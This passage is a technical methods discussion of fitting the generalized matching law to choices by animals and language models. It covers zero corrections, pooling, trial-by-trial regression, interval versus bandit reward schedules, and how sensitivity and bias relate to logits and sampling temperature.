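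A correction for zeros can also produce bias. In *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions*, a therapist moved between the two sides of a room, and the researchers measured how long a child spent on each side in five 90-second periods. They replaced times of zero with one second. One boy, Arthur, stayed on the same side for a whole session, and the fit gave a sensitivity of 0 and a log bias of 2. The logarithm of 90/1 is 1.95, so the bias reflects little more than the length of the period and the added second. With 900-second periods, the same behaviour would have given a log bias of about 3.

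The correction also affected the horizontal axis in that study. The therapist spent all of one period on one side and all of another period on the other side, so the one second added by the correction determined the two most extreme ratios. Those two points account for about 95% of the squared spread along that axis, so they have most of the influence on every child's slope.

Logistic regression handles a few zeros without correction because it uses the counts themselves. It fails with exclusive choice, since a steeper curve always makes the data more probable and the best estimate of a is therefore infinite. A common remedy is the Firth method, also called penalized likelihood, which adds a term that discourages extreme estimates. *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* explains that this method gives finite estimates where maximum likelihood has none. But exclusive choice provides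 so little information about the curve's steepness that the penalty largely determines the estimate of a.

The penalty also helps in less extreme cases. According to *Estimating logit models with small samples* (2021), maximum likelihood exaggerates the size of effects in small samples, and the Firth method removes most of that bias and reduces the variance. Whether a sample counts as small depends on how many times the rarer choice was made. *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* notes that the bias may be substantial even with 100,000 observations if only 20 of them are of the rarer kind.

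### Noise and range in the rewards

So far the reward ratios have been exact. If the experimenter plots obtained rewards instead, these are also counts, and often small ones. Suppose a chooser matches the underlying reward rates perfectly, but the experimenter estimates those rates from 20 rewards at each ratio. Chance error in the estimates scatters the points horizontally, which flattens the fitted line. The slope shrinks to roughly the true variance of the log reward ratios divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to chance. For the five ratios in the worked example, those two variances are about 0.96 and 0.26 in natural logarithms, so a true sensitivity of 1 would appear as about 0.79. With 200 rewards at each ratio, it would appear as about 0.97.

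If a chooser responds only to the rewards it has received, and not to the underlying rates, the obtained counts could be the more accurate measure. Totals for the whole run would still be inexact, because a language model makes its early choices before receiving most of the rewards in those totals. Whether to plot obtained or programmed rewards also depends on how the schedule works.

A narrow range of ratios makes the estimate of a less precise. If the experimenter in the worked example had used ratios between 0.8 and 1.25, with the same thousand choices, the standard error of a would have been about 0.4 instead of 0.07. An estimate of 0.8 would then be compatible with both indifference to reward and strong overmatching. A wider range improves precision until the choices become nearly exclusive, so a short pilot run is a good way to find a suitable range.

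### Pooling unlike choosers

Experimenters often want to pool choosers because this fills in the zeros, but the pooled sensitivity can differ from that of every chooser. Suppose one chooser ignores reward, with a sensitivity of 0, another has a sensitivity of 3, and neither has a bias. At a reward ratio of 2:1 they give 50% and 89% of their choices to the richer option, and at 4:1 they give 50% and 98%. If each makes the same number of choices, the pooled shares are 69% and 74%. A least-squares line through the pooled results has a slope of 0.85, which is a typical value for an animal.

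The rat gambling data show how much real individuals can vary. They come from four experiments with 109 rats in all. Each rat could poke its nose into any of four holes, which differed in the chance of a reward, its size and the length of the time-out after a loss. A rat that always chose the best hole would earn 13.71 pellets a minute, compared with 3.31 for the worst. For each hole, the researchers compared the rat's choices and reward rate with the totals for the other three. When a rat had chosen a hole fewer than four times, they used the programmed reward rate instead of the obtained one.

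A single group line hides differences between the rats. Many of the uninjured rats had steep slopes, some were indifferent to the reward rates, and others had negative slopes, meaning they chose the poorer holes more. They also differed in how often they repeated a choice, with one cluster doing so about 40% of the time and another about 90%. When the researchers sorted all the rats by their pattern of choices, they found five types, including rats that strongly preferred the best hole and rats that preferred one of the two risky ones.

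The task was also poorly suited to estimating sensitivity, as the researchers acknowledge. Each hole's odds never changed, so a rat that preferred a hole for some other reason would appear to respond, well or badly, to its reward rate. The paper also prints the equation with the reward ratio on the left and the choice ratio on the right. If the regression ran in that direction, neither its slope nor the slope's reciprocal is the sensitivity. The slopes from regressing each ratio on the other multiply to R², the share of variance that the line explains. With the uninjured group's R² of 0.39, a slope of 0.50 in one direction would correspond to 0.78 in the other.

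### Fitting individuals and the group together

Fitting each chooser separately avoids the pooling problem but can give very noisy estimates when each has made few choices. A hierarchical model is a compromise that gives every chooser its own a and b but assumes that these values come from a group distribution. Fitting the model estimates the individual values and the group's average and spread together.

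In the Bayesian version, the researcher starts with a probability distribution for each unknown, called a prior, and updates it with the data. Each individual estimate moves towards the group average, and it moves further the less precise it is. Suppose a group's sensitivities have an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A run's estimated sensitivity of 1.6 would move to 0.96 if its standard error were 0.4, but only to 1.44 if its standard error were 0.1.

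Villarreal, Velázquez and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian methods applied to the generalized matching law*, used this approach on pigeons' response counts and the time the birds spent on each option. They compared several versions of the model, including a latent mixture, which allows different choosers or different stretches of data to follow different rules and estimates which rule applies to each. A mixture could suit a language model that sticks with one option regardless of reward on some runs and keeps responding to reward on others, because one average sensitivity would describe neither kind of run.

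A Bayesian fit also gives a finite answer for an exclusive chooser if the prior makes extreme sensitivities unlikely, but the answer then depends heavily on the prior. A flat prior, which treats all values as equally likely, doesn't necessarily help. In 2023, Ilagan and colleagues used simulated data to compare maximum likelihood with flat-prior Bayesian fitting for layered models of this kind. Based on that work, Behaviorist Book Club's *Multilevel analysis of matching behavior*, a summary for practitioners, recommends maximum likelihood.

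### Regression on individual trials

A trial-by-trial regression uses the order of the choices, which the matching fit discards, and predicts each choice from the rewards and choices that came just before. Lee, Huh and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Signals Related to Outcome Evaluation Are Stronger in CA1 than CA3*, used both methods on rats that ran to the left or right arm of a maze for water. With the sides renamed as options 1 and 2, their regression is

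ln[p1(t) / p2(t)] = sum over j of {α(j) [R1(t − j) − R2(t − j)] + β(j) [C1(t − j) − C2(t − j)]} + γ

Here p1(t) and p2(t) are the probabilities of choosing each option on trial t, and j is the number of trials back, from 1 to 10. R1 is 1 if option 1 gave a reward on that earlier trial and 0 if not, and C1 is 1 if the rat chose option 1 and 0 if not. R2 and C2 are defined the same way for option 2. The α coefficients measure the effect of past rewards, the β coefficients measure the effect of past choices, and γ measures any remaining bias.

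Suppose only the previous trial matters, and α is 0.6, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.2. If the chooser picked option 1 and got a reward, the log odds of it choosing option 1 next are 1.3, which is a probability of 0.79. If it picked option 1 and got nothing, the probability of choosing option 1 next is 0.67. If it picked option 2 and got nothing, that probability is 0.43.

The choice terms are necessary because a reward can come only from the option that the animal chose. Consider a chooser that repeats its last choice 80% of the time and ignores rewards. A regression without choice terms would give the previous reward a coefficient of ln 4, or 1.39, because the chooser usually returns to an option that was just rewarded. With choice terms, β captures the repetition and the reward coefficient falls to about zero. Lau and Glimcher (2005), in *Dynamic Response-by-Response Models of Matching Behavior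 in Rhesus Monkeys*, needed both kinds of term to reproduce the choices of two monkeys. Their task used separate trials, and the generalized matching law still described the monkeys' settled choices well, which is some evidence against Poling and colleagues' view that the equation does not suit such tasks.

Researchers can add terms to the regression for other influences on choice. In *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, the regression has separate terms for rewards and for failures to get a reward, and a term for each session to absorb slow drifts in preference. An experimenter could similarly add a term for each run of a language model, as well as terms for the position and label of each option.

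Trial-by-trial methods can also detect changes that a matching fit would probably miss. In *Role of the hippocampal CA1 region in incremental value learning*, Jeong, Huh and colleagues (2018) temporarily silenced part of the hippocampus in 11 mice that were choosing between a side rewarded 72% of the time and one rewarded 12% of the time. A trial-by-trial learning model showed a lower learning rate, with no significant change in how consistently the mice chose the side they valued more. After the better side changed, the mice took 10.1 trials on average to reverse their preference, compared with 8.2 normally. A matching fit would use the choices they made after settling, and in those choices their preference for the richer side did not differ significantly from normal.

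The regression's coefficients can't be used directly as a and b, because they apply to differences between recent rewards, while sensitivity applies to the logarithm of a ratio of total rewards. To compare them with a and b, an experimenter can simulate choices from the fitted regression at several reward ratios and fit the matching equation to those choices.

### Checking the method on simulated choosers

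Before collecting data, an experimenter can test the whole procedure by parameter recovery. The experimenter simulates choosers with known values of a and b under the planned reward ratios and number of choices, applies the planned corrections, and checks whether the fit returns those values.

If an experimenter collects 20 choices at each of the five ratios, replaces zeros with 1 and uses least squares, the most lopsided choice ratio they can record is 20 to 1, so the largest slope they can get is 2.59. They would therefore always underestimate the sensitivity of an unbiased chooser whose true sensitivity is 3. At a ratio of 4:1, this chooser would never pick the poorer option in about 73% of sets of 20 choices. Recovery tests would reveal this limit before the experimenter paid for any model calls.

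The simulations should also include choosers that do not follow the equation. One such chooser would pick at random between two options until it first gets a reward, then choose that option for the rest of the run. If the options give rewards with probabilities p1 and p2, the first reward comes from option 1 with probability p1 / (p1 + p2). Over many runs, the choices made after the first reward will therefore divide in the ratio p1 / p2. A fit to those pooled choices, using the programmed probabilities, would give a sensitivity of 1 and no bias, which is strict matching, even though the chooser responds only to the first reward in each run. The experimenter would see this only by plotting the runs separately.

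## Which reward arrangements make the fitted sensitivity meaningful?

Depending on how the experimenter delivers rewards, the same sensitivity can reflect good performance, poor performance, or no response to reward. On an interval schedule, a reward stays available until the chooser collects it, whereas in a bandit task uncollected rewards don't carry over to the next trial. An experimenter can also leave out the history of choices and rewards, state the reward for each option in the prompt, and ask for a single choice.

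### Rewards that wait

An interval schedule can run on separate trials instead of clock time. *Bayesian deterministic decision making* (Saito, Katahira and colleagues, 2014) describes a version in which each option is either full or empty. At the start of each trial, an empty option fills with a fixed probability q, and a full one stays full. Choosing a full option collects the reward and leaves the option empty.

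An option is still empty n trials after the last visit only if it has failed to fill n times in a row, which has a probability of (1 − q)^n. The chance of payment is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

With a q of 0.1, the chance of reward is 10% one trial after the last visit, 19% after two trials and 41% after five. *The active time model of concurrent choice* (Cleaveland, 2024) gives the continuous version, 1 − e^(−t/λ), where t is the time since the last visit and λ is the schedule's average interval. Its example uses average intervals of 20 and 60 seconds and an animal that responds every 6 seconds. If the animal stays on the richer schedule, each response has a 26% chance of reward. The chance on the poorer schedule is 10% after 6 seconds and reaches 26% after 18, and from then on a response there is more likely to be rewarded.

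On an interval schedule, an occasional visit to the poorer option is worthwhile, and matching gives about the right number of visits. If the choice ratio equals the reward ratio, visits to both options are rewarded equally often. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, express the matching law in this form. To maximise reward, however, a chooser has to equalise the gain from one extra visit to each option. That gain is smaller than the average reward per visit, because more frequent visits find the option empty more often. *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal* shows that, for a chooser that samples each option at random at a fixed rate, the gain from an extra visit on an interval schedule is the square of the average reward per visit. If the averages are equal, their squares are too, so matching also maximises reward.

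The same result holds for the trial version. A chooser that picks an option at random on a fraction v of trials gets paid on q / [q + v(1 − q)] of its visits. Setting this equal for the two options gives the best choice ratio:

B1 / B2 = [q1 / (1 − q1)] / [q2 / (1 − q2)]

In one version of the mouse experiment by Trepka and colleagues, the two sides filled with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 on each trial, and a reward stayed until the mouse collected it. An agent that chooses at random with fixed probabilities gets the most rewards on this schedule by choosing the richer side six times as often as the other. The table below gives the expected results for several policies on this schedule and in a bandit task where 0.4 and 0.1 are the chances that a choice is rewarded.

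| Share of choices to option 1 | Choice ratio | Interval: rewards per 100 trials | Interval: reward ratio | Bandit: rewards per 100 trials | Bandit: reward ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 37.7 | 3.1 | 25.0 | 4 |
| 67% | 2 | 41.7 | 4.0 | 30.0 | 8 |
| 80% | 4 | 43.5 | 5.1 | 34.0 | 16 |
| 86% | 6 | 43.8 | 6.0 | 35.7 | 24 |
| 94% | 16 | 42.9 | 10.1 | 38.2 | 64 |
| 100% | – | 40.0 | – | 40.0 | – |

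On the interval schedule, rewards peak where the choice ratio and the reward ratio are both 6. The peak is rather flat, so moderate undermatching reduces rewards only slightly. For example, a chooser that gives option 1 only 67% of its choices loses about 5% of the possible rewards.

A chooser that counts trials can collect slightly more rewards than any that chooses at random. If it chooses option 2 on every seventh trial, it collects 45.2 rewards per 100 trials. Its choice ratio is still 6, but its reward ratio is about 5.1, so it overmatches slightly. Matching is therefore only nearly optimal here.

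The best policy also depends on how the rewards come back. *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal* compares three cases: a shop worker who restocks an item once it has sold, rain that refills a pail whether or not anyone has emptied it, and bees that have to start again after every attempt to take their honey. If both options refill in the same way and differ only in speed, matching is the best fixed-rate policy. If they refill in different ways, the best policy may undermatch or overmatch, depending on which option is richer. An experimenter who uses matching as a benchmark should therefore give both options the same refilling rule.

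In other tasks where past choices affect rewards, matching can be a bad policy. Sakai and Fukai give an example in which option 1 always gives a reward if the previous choice was option 2 and never does if it was option 1. Option 2 gives a reward with probability 0.2 after option 1 and 0.4 after option 2. An agent that chooses randomly with fixed probabilities matches when it picks option 1 on 75% of trials, which earns it 0.25 rewards per trial. It would earn 0.45 if it picked option 1 on only 25% of trials, and an agent that strictly alternated between the options would earn 0.6.

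Even on an ordinary interval schedule, a sensitivity of 1 doesn't show that every choice followed reward. Wearden (1983), in *Undermatching and Overmatching as Deviations from the Matching Law*, modelled responding as a series of bursts. In this model, the animal allocates most bursts by strict matching but some at random, which produces undermatching. It also prolongs bursts on the option where it starts more of them, which produces overmatching. If option 1 supplies four times as much reward as option 2 and 20% of bursts are random, option 1 gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 74%, of the bursts, which is 2.8 times as many as option 2. If its bursts are also 1.4 times as long, the ratio of responses is 4.0, the same as the ratio of rewards, because the two departures cancel out.

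Wearden's model predicts that undermatching is more common than overmatching and that any overmatching is small, which agreed with the data he had. A language model that makes one choice per trial doesn't respond in bursts, but an extra tendency to repeat its more frequent choice could have the same effect as bursts.

### Rewards that do not wait

In a bandit task, an option does not become more likely to give a reward while the chooser is picking other options. If the reward probabilities are 0.4 for option 1 and 0.1 for option 2, each choice of option 2 yields 0.3 fewer rewards on average than a choice of option 1, however long ago option 2 was last chosen. Once the chooser knows which option is better, its best policy is to pick that option every time.

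A moderate sensitivity therefore indicates lost reward. If the chooser's sensitivity to the payment probabilities is 1, it picks option 1 on 80% of trials and earns 34 rewards per 100 trials, instead of the 40 it would earn by always picking option 1. On the interval schedule, the same 80% share earned more than exclusive choice did.

Sakai and Fukai distinguish "probability matching", which is choosing options in proportion to their reward probabilities, from the matching law, which concerns obtained rewards. Exclusive choice trivially satisfies the matching law, because one option receives all the choices and yields all the rewards.

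Choosing the poorer option is sometimes reasonable in a bandit task too. The chooser has to try both options to learn which is better, and *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm* notes an argument that it should keep sampling the poorer option if the odds may change. A low sensitivity over the first 20 trials is therefore much weaker evidence of a problem than the same sensitivity over the last 20 trials of a long run with fixed odds.

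Animals sometimes match even when matching earns them less reward. Kubanek and Snyder (2015), in *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands on Neural Computation*, argue that researchers consistently find strict matching in tasks where it is optimal or near-optimal, but they report an exception. Their two monkeys chose between targets that gave different amounts of water, with average amounts in a ratio of 3:1 or 1.5:1. The better target changed every 7 to 17 trials, and uncollected rewards did not carry over to later trials. At 3:1, strict matching to the average amounts would give the richer target 75% of choices, and the monkeys gave it 73.5% and 71.9%. At 1.5:1, strict matching would give it 60%, and the monkeys gave it 60.0% and 61.6%.

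Kubanek and Snyder fitted a learning model to these choices, then optimized its parameters to collect as much water as possible. The optimized model overmatched and collected substantially more water. It differed mainly in comparing the two values much more sharply, so that a small advantage determined the choice. In a simulation with noisy neurons, sharper comparison required exponentially more neurons, and Kubanek and Snyder suggest that matching may be a compromise between collecting more reward and using fewer neurons. Their evidence that sharper comparison needs more neurons comes from the simulation, not from recordings of the monkeys' brains.

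### A slope of 1 from a chooser that ignores reward

The monkeys' sensitivity is close to 1 when we compare their choices with the amounts on offer. It would be about half that if we used the amounts they obtained, because obtained amounts depend directly on choices in a task where rewards don't stay available until collected. The same dependence can make a chooser that ignores reward look like a perfect matcher.

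Let p1 and p2 be the payment probabilities in a bandit task. The expected rewards from B1 and B2 choices are

R1 = p1 B1 and R2 = p2 B2

Dividing the first by the second, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ln(B1 / B2) = ln(R1 / R2) − ln(p1 / p2)

If p1/p2 is the same in every run, the last term is a constant, and the equation describes a straight line with a slope of 1. This is true no matter how the chooser decides.

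Suppose each option gives a reward with probability 0.25, and a chooser unaffected by rewards makes 100 choices in each of three runs. Perhaps it tends to repeat whichever option it picked first.

| Choices of options 1 and 2 | Expected rewards from options 1 and 2 | Choice ratio | Reward ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 22.5 and 2.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 and 50 | 12.5 and 12.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 90 | 2.5 and 22.5 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

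A fit to these three points gives a sensitivity of 1 and no bias, which is strict matching. In real runs, chance variation in the reward counts would lower the fitted sensitivity a little, making the result look even more like an animal's.

If option 1 paid with a probability of 0.75 instead, the same choices would give reward ratios of 27, 3 and 1/3. The slope would still be 1, but b would be 1/3, an apparent preference for option 2 that the chooser does not have. The planet task of Wang and colleagues uses these two reward conditions. Fitting choices to obtained rewards across the runs of either condition would not show whether the models followed reward.

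Researchers on animal choice met a similar problem decades ago. In 1979, Herrnstein and Heyman gave pigeons a choice between an interval schedule and one that gave food after a varying number of pecks. The birds matched, although they would have got more food by pecking the second schedule more. Herrnstein and Heyman took this as evidence that matching is more basic than maximising reward. Ziriax and Silberberg then simulated the same schedules in *Concurrent Variable-Interval Variable-Ratio Schedules Can Provide Only Weak Evidence for Matching* (1984), using choice ratios they had picked, and found matching over a wide range of those ratios. They also pushed three real birds towards chosen ratios by changing how long the food was available, and the birds' choices still generally matched the number of rewards. They concluded that, on these schedules, the rewards may follow the choices instead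 of the other way round.

The remedy is to vary the programmed ratio, p1/p2, and use it as the horizontal axis. The experimenter sets this ratio, so the choices cannot influence it, and the expected slope is 0 for a chooser that ignores reward.

Varying the programmed reward ratio does not make the fitted sensitivity meaningful if the fit still uses obtained rewards. Suppose the chooser that ignores rewards produces the same three splits at each of five programmed ratios (1:4, 1:2, 1:1, 2:1 and 4:1), so its choices are unrelated to the programmed ratio. A regression on the expected obtained rewards still gives a slope of 0.77, which is not far from the typical animal result.

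If a chooser does respond to reward, fitting its choices to obtained rewards gives a lower sensitivity than fitting them to programmed reward probabilities. If its choice ratio is b(p1/p2)^s, its reward ratio is b(p1/p2)^(1+s), so the slope on obtained rewards is s / (1 + s). A programmed sensitivity of 1 becomes 0.5, and a sensitivity of 3 becomes 0.75. The fitted bias also moves toward 1, from b to b^(1/(1+s)). The obtained slope approaches 1 as the chooser approaches exclusive choice but never exceeds it. For this reason, Trepka and colleagues note that their monkeys, whose rewards were not held over until collected, could overmatch only through chance fluctuations.

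This may explain part of the low sensitivity in Li and colleagues' card experiment, which also did not hold uncollected rewards for later choices. By this formula, the controls' slope of 0.37 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.59 to the programmed odds. The conversion is rough because it ignores chance variation and any differences between participants.

An interval schedule weakens the link between choices and obtained rewards. In the earlier table, raising the choice ratio from 1 to 16 multiplies the reward ratio by 16 in the bandit task but only by about 3 on the interval schedule. The link does not vanish, though. Saito and colleagues simulated a chooser that always picks the option with the higher estimated chance of payment and wrongly assumes that its choices have no effect on later rewards. On an interval schedule with fixed filling probabilities, it came to pick the richer option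 exclusively, which is not the best policy there. A fit to its obtained rewards nevertheless gave a sensitivity near 1 and almost no bias, because the same option received nearly all the choices and supplied nearly all the rewards. (Saito and colleagues put the reward ratio on the vertical axis, but their points lay so close to the matching line that this should make little difference.)

If a model tries only one option, it gets no evidence about the other. When its choices are fitted against the programmed reward ratio, a slope of 0 could then mean either that rewards don't affect its choices or that it never received the rewards that would have changed them. The experimenter should therefore keep the obtained reward counts and check how often the model chose each option in each run.

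### An interval schedule in text

The trial version of the interval schedule needs only small changes for a text-only model. The experimenter's program keeps a record of which options are full, fills the empty ones at random before each trial, and reports only the outcome of the model's choice. A condensed prompt might be:

> There are two boxes, A and B. Before each round, a coin may appear in an empty box, and it stays there until you open that box. Round 1: A, one coin. Round 2: A, empty. Round 3: B, one coin. Which box do you open in round 4? Box

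For a language model, time has to be measured in trials. A pigeon can pause while food becomes available, but in the model's task each box gets exactly one chance to fill per choice, however long the model takes to answer. Sakai and Fukai point out that a task with fixed steps can represent free responding if the steps are short and doing nothing is an option. The experimenter could therefore add a third answer, "wait", and leave it out of the choice ratio. Numbering the rounds lets the model work out how many rounds ago it last opened each box.

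The second sentence of the prompt, which says that coins stay in the boxes, could change the result. Sakai and Fukai prove that a learner which tries to maximise reward but ignores the effect of its past choices on current payments will settle on matching. A model told about the waiting coins might take this effect into account and count rounds instead of matching. To compare models, the experimenter should tell either all of them or none of them about the waiting coins.

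Some models might simply alternate between the boxes. To discourage this, the program could withhold payment on the first choice after a switch while leaving any coin in the box. But penalties for switching affected the slope in the pigeon experiments, so it would be sensible to run the task both with and without the penalty.

The experimenter also has to choose the filling probabilities. The simulations in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity* kept the sum of the two at 0.5, which would allow pairs such as 0.4 and 0.1 or 0.25 and 0.25. With 0.4 and 0.1, the ratio of the probabilities is 4, but the best choice ratio for random choosing is 6. A perfect matcher would therefore appear to overmatch, with a slope of about 1.3 when log choice ratios are fitted against log probability ratios. Using the ratio of the two options' q/(1 − q) values as the programmed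 ratio, where q is an option's filling probability, corrects this.

Much lower probabilities, such as 0.04 and 0.01, would also nearly remove the discrepancy and make the obtained rewards depend far less on the choices. But a model that matched would then find only about 4.9 coins in 100 rounds, so the histories would have to be very long. A model that split its choices evenly would find about 4.8, so there would be almost no incentive to match.

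### Payoffs stated in the prompt

A simpler prompt could state that box A pays 40 coins and box B pays 10, and ask for one choice in a fresh context. The experimenter sets both payoffs, so the model's choices cannot change them and create the feedback that produces the spurious slope of 1. Repeated samples from the same prompt are also independent, which avoids the correlation between choices within a run.

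When the rewards are written out for the model, the experimenter gets no evidence about learning. The slope measures how the model responds to two written numbers, and a model that reliably picks 40 over 10 might still fail to notice which box had yielded more over the last 50 rounds. The larger reward is also always the better choice, so unless the two are almost equal, a competent model will choose it every time and its sensitivity will have no finite estimate.

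If choices vary, the experimenter can check whether they depend on the ratio of the payoffs. The matching equation predicts the same choices for payoffs of 40 against 10 as for 4 against 1. A model that responds to the difference between the payoffs would choose the larger one more often at 40 against 10, and a single value of the sensitivity a could not describe both cases.

As a compromise, the experimenter could write the history in advance. The prompt would list 20 past rounds, with choices and outcomes, and ask only for the next choice. The model would have to work out the rewards from the record, as in a bandit task, but its own choices could not change that record. This would show how the model responds to a given history, but not whether its own choices would produce a similar one.

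## What do the parameters become when the chooser is a language model?

If a language model answers with a single token, A or B, we can write its sensitivity and bias in terms of its logits. Let u1 and u2 be the logits of the tokens for options 1 and 2, and T the temperature. In the softmax formula, both tokens' probabilities have the same divisor, which cancels when we take their ratio:

P1 / P2 = exp[(u1 − u2) / T]

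Now suppose that each logit rises with the logarithm of the option's reward:

u1 = c1 + k ln r1 and u2 = c2 + k ln r2

Here k is how strongly the logits respond to reward, and c1 and c2 stand for everything else that favours each token, such as its place in the prompt. Substituting these into the first equation gives

P1 / P2 = exp[(c1 − c2) / T] × (r1 / r2)^(k/T)

This is the generalized matching law, with a = k/T and ln b = (c1 − c2)/T.

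### What temperature changes

Temperature divides both k and c1 − c2, so it changes sensitivity and bias together. The earlier worked example had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a bias of 1.5. If those values came from a model at a temperature of 1, k is 0.8 and c1 − c2 is 0.405. The table shows what the same logits would produce at other temperatures.

| Temperature | Sensitivity a | Bias b | Choices of option 1 in 100 when option 2 pays double | At equal pay | When option 1 pays double |
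|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.22 | 48 | 55 | 62 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.50 | 46 | 60 | 72 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.66 | 45 | 62 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.25 | 43 | 69 | 87 |
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 57.7 | 18 | 98 | 100 |

This model undermatches at a temperature of 1, has a sensitivity of exactly 1 at 0.8, and overmatches at 0.5. Saying that a language model undermatches therefore means little without the temperature. If the experimenters know the temperature, they can multiply a by T to recover k and compare it with the k of models run at other settings. If the provider hides or ignores the setting, they can measure only k/T.

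The indifference ratio, b^(−1/a), is the reward ratio at which the two logits are equal. It does not depend on temperature, because dividing equal logits by any T leaves them equal. It equals exp[−(c1 − c2)/k], which is 0.60 in every row of the table. The model is therefore equally likely to choose either option when option 1 pays 6 coins and option 2 pays 10, so its preference for option 1 is worth 40% of option 2's pay.

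The indifference ratio is calculated from both the bias and the sensitivity, so errors in either estimate affect it. With the thousand independent choices of the worked example, its 95% interval is roughly 0.50 to 0.72. The ratio also becomes extreme when the model hardly responds to reward. With the same bias of 1.5 but a sensitivity of 0.1, it would be 0.017, and a small error in the sensitivity would change it severalfold.

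### Reading utilities from logits

Economists have long linked softmax to human choice through random utility models, in which a person assigns each option a fixed utility, adds a random shock to each, and picks the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that softmax sampling is equivalent to such a model. The logits are the utilities, the shocks come from a Gumbel distribution, and temperature multiplies the shocks. The proof fixes one token's shock, multiplies the probabilities that each other token has a lower total, and averages over the possible values of the fixed shock, which gives the softmax formula.

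An economist studying people has to infer their utilities from their choices. With an open-weight model, whose weights are public, a researcher can read the logits directly. Buchanan and Foster did this for seven open-weight models and estimated the same quantities from repeated choices for five closed ones. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, and asked for A or B. They assumed that a portfolio's utility is

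V = μ − βR

where μ is the expected return in percent and R is the square of the return plus the square of the standard deviation. A positive β means that the model avoids risk. The difference between the two logits is then κ(V1 − V2), where κ converts utility into logits, apart from any effect of position, which they removed by swapping the portfolios.

Buchanan and Foster ran each open-weight model once per prompt to get both logits, then estimated κ and β by linear regression. They sampled each closed model 20 times per prompt at a temperature of 1 and estimated the same parameters by maximum likelihood. All twelve models were risk averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. The values of κ varied much more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B.

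In this method, κ/T acts as sensitivity. The risk parameter β is more like the indifference ratio, because it is one slope divided by another and temperature cancels. Two models can rank the options the same way and still have very different sensitivities. One prompt offered a choice between a portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. By their estimates, ignoring position, the second portfolio has the higher value for both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4, but at a temperature of 1 Llama would choose it only 53% of the time and Gemma more than 99.9% of the time.

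The choice of portfolios also affected the estimates. Buchanan and Foster had picked pairs that would make the regression precise. When they drew pairs at random instead, κ rose in all seven open-weight models, by between 7% and 47%, while β changed by at most 12%. If the assumed utility were exactly right, κ should not depend on the choice of pairs. In a matching experiment, the estimated sensitivity could likewise change with the rewards the experimenter picks.

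Although β does not depend on temperature, it can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. When the prompt listed the portfolios in a compact format, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is almost no risk aversion.

Adding an option can also change the odds between the original two, because describing it changes the prompt and the model then computes new logits for A and B. Within a single prompt, other tokens' logits do not affect P1/P2. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. Their average score for Gemma 4 is what we would get if this changed the odds between the first two by a factor of about 15 every time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the equivalent factor is about 1.2. An experimenter who adds a "wait" answer to an interval task should therefore estimate a and b again, even though "wait" is not part of the choice ratio.

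### Ratios or differences?

The derivation of the matching law assumed that logits follow the logarithm of reward. Suppose instead that they follow the reward itself, so that u = c + mr. Then

P1 / P2 = exp[(c1 − c2) / T] × exp[m(r1 − r2) / T]

and the odds depend on the difference between the rewards, not their ratio. Worthy, Maddox and Markman (2008), in *Ratio and Difference Comparisons of Expected Reward in Decision Making Tasks*, point out that researchers often ignore the distinction between two common choice rules.

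We can distinguish the two rules with the earlier check on payoffs written in the prompt, by multiplying both rewards by the same number and seeing whether the odds change. In the table, both choosers have no bias and a temperature of 1. They agree on the first pair because a is 0.72 and m is 0.5.

| Rewards offered | Choices of the larger, ratio rule | Choices of the larger, difference rule |
|---|---|---|
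| 2 against 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 4 against 2 | 62% | 73% |
| 20 against 10 | 62% | 99% |
| 11 against 10 | 52% | 62% |

The last row is a useful check in the other direction because it has the same difference as the first row but a ratio close to 1.

If the model always takes the larger reward, both rules will fit and the test can't distinguish them. With an open-weight model, the experimenter can compare the logits instead, because the gap between them can keep growing after the choices have become one-sided. Another version of the test keeps the real amounts the same and changes the unit, offering 2 dollars against 1 and then 200 cents against 100. A model that responds to the ratio, or that converts the amounts before comparing them, should treat the two prompts alike. A model that responds to the difference between the written numbers should treat them differently.

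Under a difference rule, the fitted slope depends heavily on the units of reward. *Motor response vigour and visual fixation patterns reflect subjective valuation during intertemporal choice* reports two softmax fits to the same set of people's choices involving delayed rewards, one using the actual reward values and the other using rescaled values. The slope was 0.43 in the first fit and 27.23 in the second, although the average estimate of how much people discounted delayed rewards was the same.

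If a language model follows the difference rule, its fitted sensitivity will depend on how many coins are on offer. Let S be the total of the two rewards. When the rewards are nearly equal, the difference between them is about S/2 times the logarithm of their ratio, so the matching equation would give a sensitivity of about mS/(2T). For the same model, with m = 0.1 and a temperature of T = 1, the sensitivity is about 0.5, which is undermatching, when the rewards add up to 10 coins, about 1 when they add up to 20, and about 5 when they add up to 100.

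### Do logits follow the logarithm of reward?

There is some evidence that a language model's utility rises with the logarithm of quantity. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred and estimated utilities from the answers. When outcomes differed in quantity, a logarithmic utility often fitted very well. Under such a utility, the gap between two quantities of the same good depends only on their ratio, as the matching law requires. But Mazeika and colleagues assumed normally distributed random shocks rather than Gumbel ones. The resulting odds are close to a power function of that ratio when preferences are moderate, but more extreme than a power function when preferences are strong.

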